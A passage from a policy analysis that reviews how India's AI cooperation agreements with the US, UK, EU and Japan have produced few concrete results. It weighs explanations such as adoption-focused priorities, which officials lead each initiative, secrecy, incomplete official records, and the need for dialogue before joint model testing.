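The Indian government's emphasis on adoption and development is easier to document. Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech, all about uses in fields such as farming, education and public services. The IndiaAI Mission allocated about 95 times as much to financing start-ups as to its safety pillar. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider these priorities reasonable, because wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than the dangers of frontier AI.

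Several promises about adoption have done no better than promises about safety, which suggests that these priorities are not the main reason announcements are hard to turn into work. The UK centre, meant for fields such as health and finance, has no known project. The EU and India have no known joint language model or dataset, and India and the United States have not published their roadmap for AI infrastructure. The emphasis on adoption probably does explain why safety gets so little money.

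A named body agreed to provide something specific in some cases, such as the UK–India telecoms centre, which has £24 million, and Japan's offer of supercomputer time. Most of the AI promises in the table, whether or not they concern safety, lack such a commitment.

### Partners' priorities and the officials in charge

The American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The US government's wider priorities also changed, which helps explain why nobody revived the promise of common benchmarks.

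This explanation has limits, however. The Biden administration made the promise in January 2023 and had two years to carry it out before leaving office. Britain's promises on bias never gave its safety institute a role, so renaming the institute is unlikely to have prevented Britain from keeping them. Both institutes have remained active in the Network, and the British one signed its agreement with Australia after the name change. The EU's AI Office kept its name and responsibilities, yet its agreement with India has still produced no known joint test.

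Security advisers led the American and British initiatives, and trade officials have a large part in the EU council, so all three might be expected to put other subjects ahead of AI safety. In defence, however, the American initiative achieved results that had been hard to reach. Talks on India's purchase of 31 US drones went back to at least 2016. Chaudhuri and Bhandari considered the security advisers' involvement critical in reviving the deal, which the two governments signed in October 2024. Officials also took only about two months to set up INDUS-X, a programme linking defence start-ups and investors in the two countries. A small group met in Delhi in April 2023, held weekly calls, and launched the programme that June, the day before Prime Minister Modi arrived in Washington.

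Unlike AI testing, INDUS-X already had a defence innovation agency in each country to run it, and the two agencies had signed a memorandum in 2017. Senior officials could therefore push an existing partnership instead of creating one, and the leaders' visit set a deadline. Diplomats lead Japan's AI dialogue with India, and there is no known joint work on testing there either, which counts against the theory that the lack of such work is explained by which officials lead.

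In Britain's case, weak political backing may matter more than who leads the initiative. Chaudhuri and colleagues feared that without stronger support it would become just another science and technology "bridge" like those both countries already have with several others.

Kaushik argues that the non-binding UK–India memoranda leave projects exposed to bureaucratic friction and to each new government's priorities, and proposes a permanent secretariat to keep the projects going. The secretariat is a good idea, because somebody would then be responsible for progress between the six-monthly reviews. The legal argument is weaker. A binding promise to "explore cooperation" would not achieve much. The telecoms centre came out of the same initiative and still obtained money, and governments support the International AI Safety Report without a treaty.

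### Work outside public view

The public record could understate how much cooperation took place if some of it was secret. Two governments that tested whether a model can find weaknesses in military or banking software would have good reason to hide the results. Security advisers can also exchange warnings about a model without leaving a public record. The lack of a published result is therefore weak evidence that no such work happened.

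Other promises are much harder to fulfil in secret. A common benchmark is useful only if evaluators in both countries can run it, and a bias challenge needs entrants. A research centre can keep some projects confidential, but it will usually want students and outside partners to know about it. Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for the missing results under most of the American and British promises, though it could hide some work under the EU agreement or future work in the Pax Silica group.

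Official records can also be incomplete for ordinary reasons. When the parliamentary committee asked about international partnerships on AI, the IT ministry listed GPAI, the G20, UN texts and the AI summits. Its answer, which seems to date from early 2025, did not mention the American and British initiatives or the EU council, though all of them existed by then. It also left out the French analysis that CERT-In had co-signed, which appears under cybersecurity in the same committee report. The committee had asked about partnerships "within the legal framework", so officials may have read the question narrowly.

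This answer is weak evidence that the ministry had forgotten its bilateral promises, but it shows that an official list can omit real cooperation. Members of parliament could learn more by asking about one promise at a time, because the ministry could not easily use a list of summits to answer a question about who hosts the UK centre, how many people work there and what it has spent.

### Does dialogue have to come first?

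Indian officials could defend this record by arguing that institutes need to talk before they can test models together. They need to agree on which risks matter, how to grade a model's answers and who may see confidential results. They also need to trust each other with findings that could embarrass a company or help an attacker. Chaudhuri and Bhandari are similarly patient about iCET, which they call a process, and think a full assessment would need five or ten years of evidence.

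Their account of export controls best supports this defence. The first iCET fact sheet, in early 2023, did not mention export controls. In later conversations, American officials learned that many Indian start-ups could not afford lawyers to explain the rules, and participants identified the officials who could deal with the problem. Those conversations led to the trade dialogue and workshops that sped up some licences.

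The defence holds only if AI cooperation has left a similar record. Each agreement should be more specific than the one before. Officials should be able to name a contact at each institute, the questions their talks have settled and the rules for handling confidential findings. An agreed set of test prompts or a date for a pilot would be even stronger evidence. Governments could publish most of this without revealing sensitive details about a model.

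The record so far is mixed on whether dialogue leads to testing. Japan and India held their first AI dialogue in April 2026 and endorsed work on model evaluation three months later, which fits that argument. The EU and India also became more specific over nearly three years, but the European Commission's account of their July 2026 meeting did not mention testing. The American promise included common benchmarks in 2023, but the 2026 AI partnership did not mention them, so there is no sign that dialogue was leading to testing there.

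Talks can also go on for too long. The Network ran its first joint test about six months after governments agreed in Seoul to create it, although the institutes that ran the test were already operating. An October 2026 opinion piece in Hindustan Times warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will "inherit their answers". Some disagreements only appear during a test, such as whether a Telugu answer that misses the question should count as safe. India and a partner could run a small trial on a downloadable model while their officials discuss the harder cases.
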